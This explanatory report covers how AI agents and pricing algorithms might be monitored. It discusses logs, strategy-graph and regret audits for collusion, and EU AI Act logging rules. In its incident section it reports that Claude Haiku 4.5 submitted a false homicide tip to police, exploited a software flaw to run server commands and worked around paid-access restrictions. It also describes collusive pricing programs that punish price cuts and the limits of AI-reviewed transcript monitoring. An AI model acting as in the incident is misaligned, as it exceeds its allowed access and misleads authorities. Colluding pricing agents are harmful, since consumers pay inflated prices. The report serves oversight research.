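A similar rule for AI agents would let monitors tell which agents work for the same person. Identifiers alone can't show this, because a hundred agents, each with its own valid identifier, might all work for one person. The rule would be easiest to apply to customers of large deployers, since they already have accounts with those companies.

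People who run downloadable models themselves would be harder to reach. Chan and colleagues suggest involving companies that rent out computing power, because a person running a very large number of agents needs a lot of it and will probably rent it. This check could help against harms that take many agents, such as flooding a network. It would miss a person running a few agents on a home computer, though, and one agent is enough to make a false report to the police.

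### Why a log shows only one path

Even a complete log of an agent's actions doesn't show what it would have done in other circumstances. Collusion often depends on responses that were never triggered, such as retaliation against a price cut.

Suppose two firms use pricing programs that set either a high or a low price based on both firms' last prices. The table shows two possible pairs of programs.

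| Last prices (firm A, firm B) | Next prices if the programs punish cuts | Next prices if the programs never react |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High, high | High, high | High, high |
| Low, high | Low, low | High, high |
| High, low | Low, low | High, high |
| Low, low | High, high | High, high |

If both firms start with the high price, they charge it forever, so the two pairs of programs produce the same log. With the first pair, a firm that cut its price would lose profit in the next round, when both firms charge the low price. With the second, a firm could cut its price without retaliation, but neither program does. A longer log wouldn't help tell the pairs apart, because the prices never change.

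Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, study what a regulator could learn by testing firms' pricing programs directly. The regulator would get access to a fixed copy of each firm's decision policy, the rule that sets its price in every situation. It would enter every possible combination of the firms' last prices and record the responses. It wouldn't need the source code or the training data.

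The result is a strategy graph, with a point for each combination of prices, or state, and an arrow to the state that follows it. The arrows eventually lead to a state that repeats, or a cycle of states, called the attractor. In the example, the attractor is "high, high" for both pairs, but the routes to it differ. If the programs punish price cuts, both states with unequal prices lead to "low, low" before reaching "high, high".

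Two measures capture this difference. The first, maximum betweenness, measures the largest bottleneck on the way to the attractor. For each state outside the attractor, the regulator counts the states whose path to the attractor passes through it, including the state itself. The largest count is 3 for the programs that punish and 1 for those that never react. The second measure, attractor in-degree, is the number of arrows that lead directly into the attractor, averaged over its states if there are several. It is 2 for the programs that punish and 4 for the others.

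The graph alone isn't enough either, because the measures ignore the prices themselves. Two programs that always charge the low price would produce a graph of the same shape as two that always charge the high price. In this example, the regulator needs the log to learn that prices are high and the graph to learn that the programs punish price cuts.

### Tests on 1,800 pairs of policies

Eschenbaum and Meylahn first studied a game with two firms and three prices, for which they could list all 101 equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing only its own. They chose measures that distinguished the collusive equilibria from the competitive ones, then tested those measures on 1,800 pairs of programs that had learned to set prices by trial and error, using Q-learning. These programs chose from 15 prices, which gives 225 possible states.

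The researchers scored each pair with a collusion index,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit under competition, and πᴹ is the profit if the firms priced together like a monopolist. The index is 0 for competition and 1 for full collusion. Across all 1,800 pairs, it had a correlation of +0.67 with maximum betweenness and −0.67 with attractor in-degree. Either measure alone therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index, which is useful for choosing firms to investigate but far too little to convict one.

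The measures worked best when there was collusion to detect. Programs that gave future profits little weight mostly competed, and neither measure was clearly related to the index in those cases. The measures' correlations with the index were +0.73 and −0.56 when programs gave future profits the most weight.

In another test, the researchers took programs that had learned to collude with one rival and matched them with programs from other training runs. The average index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. The high profits therefore depended on the particular pair of policies, so a regulator that examined only one firm's program could miss the collusion.

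The method also misses some collusion by design, because it looks for firms that return to high prices after a punishment, not for firms that punish forever. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria it classed as competitive contained a high price protected by permanent punishment. Learned policies rarely used permanent punishment in the tests, but Daian and colleagues' model of bidding bots relies on that threat.

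Applying the method to a language-model agent would be much harder. If n firms choose from m prices and remember the last l rounds, the number of states is

m^(n·l)

Two firms that each choose from 15 prices and remember one round have 225 possible states, while five firms with the same prices and a memory of two rounds have about 577 billion. A language model also responds to text, so nobody could list every state. An auditor could test a sample of situations, but might miss the one that triggers a punishment. The auditor would also have to confirm that the tested copy was the version the firm used, and that the firm hadn't updated it since.

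### Auditing a seller's own data

Hartline, Long and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) takes a different approach, which Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe as a statistical audit of the data that pricing algorithms collect. The audit is based on regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller that competes as well as it can should have little regret, whereas a colluding seller passes up profit it could have made by undercutting its rivals.

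In an invented example, two sellers can each make a product for $1. Each charges $2, sells 50 units and earns $50 per round. If one had charged $1.80 while the other stayed at $2, it would have sold 90 units and earned $72, so its regret is $22 per round.

Suppose both sellers charge $1.20, and each sells 60 units and makes a profit of $12. A seller that cut its price to $1.10 would sell 100 units and earn $10, and one that raised it to $1.30 would sell 30 and earn $9. If no other price would earn more than $12, each seller's regret is zero.

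To calculate regret, the auditor has to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The seller's program therefore needs to try other prices occasionally and record the results. A log that contains only the usual price has the same weakness as the log of constant high prices above. Trading bots' public records rarely include anything like these experiments.

One practical advantage of the audit over a strategy graph is that the seller's own data can be enough, so the auditor doesn't need access to rivals' programs. But high regret doesn't prove collusion, since a badly designed program can also miss profitable prices. An audit limited to prices would also miss some agreements. If two firms secretly agreed to stay out of each other's territory, each could still charge the most profitable price in its own and show low regret.

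### Logs that nobody checked in time

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in a form on the site, indicating that it might have information about the case.

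Anthropic discovered this more than two months later, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News. That was 81 days after the submission. The police then found the tip in their records. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

Two organisations therefore had a record of the same event, and neither noticed it for weeks. Anthropic knew which model it was running and what task it had set, so the delay can't be explained by the missing information that hampers blockchain monitors. The case is closer to the Coinbase scheme, in which the suspicious trades were public for months before anyone pointed them out. An agent identifier on the form would have shown the police where the tip came from only if somebody had looked at it.

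Anthropic disclosed the tip two days later along with other unintended actions. Besides submitting sensitive forms and using shortened links, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that assessment.

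The break-ins during security tests show that such cases are hard to find even for the company that holds the logs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set of transcripts from tests with internet access that the search had missed. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

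Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Even one false alarm per 10,000 reviewed transcripts would have left staff with about 920 to check. Because the reviewer was also a Claude model, it might have missed some of the same things as the models it was reviewing. Outside researchers with access to the transcripts could test for this by reviewing them with a different model.

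### Privacy and front-running

Making agents' logs public would let more people look for misconduct, but it would also expose the agents' users. If an agent reads someone's email and books their medical appointments, its log records much of that person's private life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such records for surveillance. They suggest collecting less data when the risk is low, removing names where possible, and requiring investigators to justify access to identifiable records.

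Some customers pay for services meant to keep no logs, though even these may keep them briefly. Google's version kept them for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024. This protects customers' secrets, but a company that kept logs for only that long couldn't have investigated an event like the false tip 81 days after it happened.

Public logs can also cost an agent money. In *The CoinAlg Bind*, Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues (2026) study collective investment algorithms, which are trading strategies shared by a group of investors. They call an algorithm "transparent" if outsiders can predict its trades, either from its code or by querying what it would do in a given situation. An outsider can then buy first and push up the price the algorithm pays. The "cost of transparency" is the difference between the algorithm's profit and what it would earn if the same strategy were secret.

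The algorithm could protect itself by refusing to pay more than the current price, but its opponent could then buy just enough each time to push the price over that limit and cancel the trade. Fábrega and colleagues show that in a repeated game, the threat of doing this forever can force the algorithm to accept some exploitation. Their model assumes that the opponent can always get its transaction in first, which isn't guaranteed on a real blockchain.

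Secrecy can also hurt investors, because an insider who knows a secret strategy can exploit the others. The paper proves that this kind of unfair advantage requires some secrecy. Not every secret strategy is unfair, though, since the inside information may be worthless. In simulations using Uniswap trades from June 2024 to July 2025, even small leaks from a secret algorithm let insiders take significant value.

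These results are about predicting future trades, not publishing past ones. Yu and colleagues apply them more broadly, writing that agents with public wallet addresses are structurally vulnerable to front-running. A public address exposes an agent to front-running only if its past trades reveal enough to predict the next one. The three wallets on Base were predictable in this way because they sold at regular intervals. But Fábrega and colleagues classify all seven AI investment funds in their survey as private because the funds' decision rules are secret, even though platforms for such funds publish trading histories.

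Delaying publication would therefore give more protection to an agent that often changes its strategy than to one that keeps repeating it. Access to the decision policy is riskier than access to old trades, because a regulator with a working copy could predict what the agent will do next. An employee who leaked or misused the copy would have the same advantage that the paper attributes to insiders.

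A deployer could use one feature of blockchains without making its logs public, by publishing a hash of each day's log. The hash would reveal practically nothing about the log's contents. If an investigator later obtained the log, the hash would show whether anyone had changed it since that day, but not whether it was complete or accurate to begin with.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and allow monitoring after the system is on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use the systems to keep any logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months.

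None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU passed an amending law that postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

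Even then, many agents will fall outside the rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading in crypto assets, so Article 12 probably wouldn't require logging for an agent that does only that. The Act also lets authorities request logs from providers but doesn't make the logs public. This protects users' privacy, but it means outside researchers can't search the logs for misconduct as they can search a blockchain.

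The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic found the January 2026 break-in no earlier than August, at least six months after it happened. The Act's logging rules didn't apply to that test, but a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could already have deleted the evidence.
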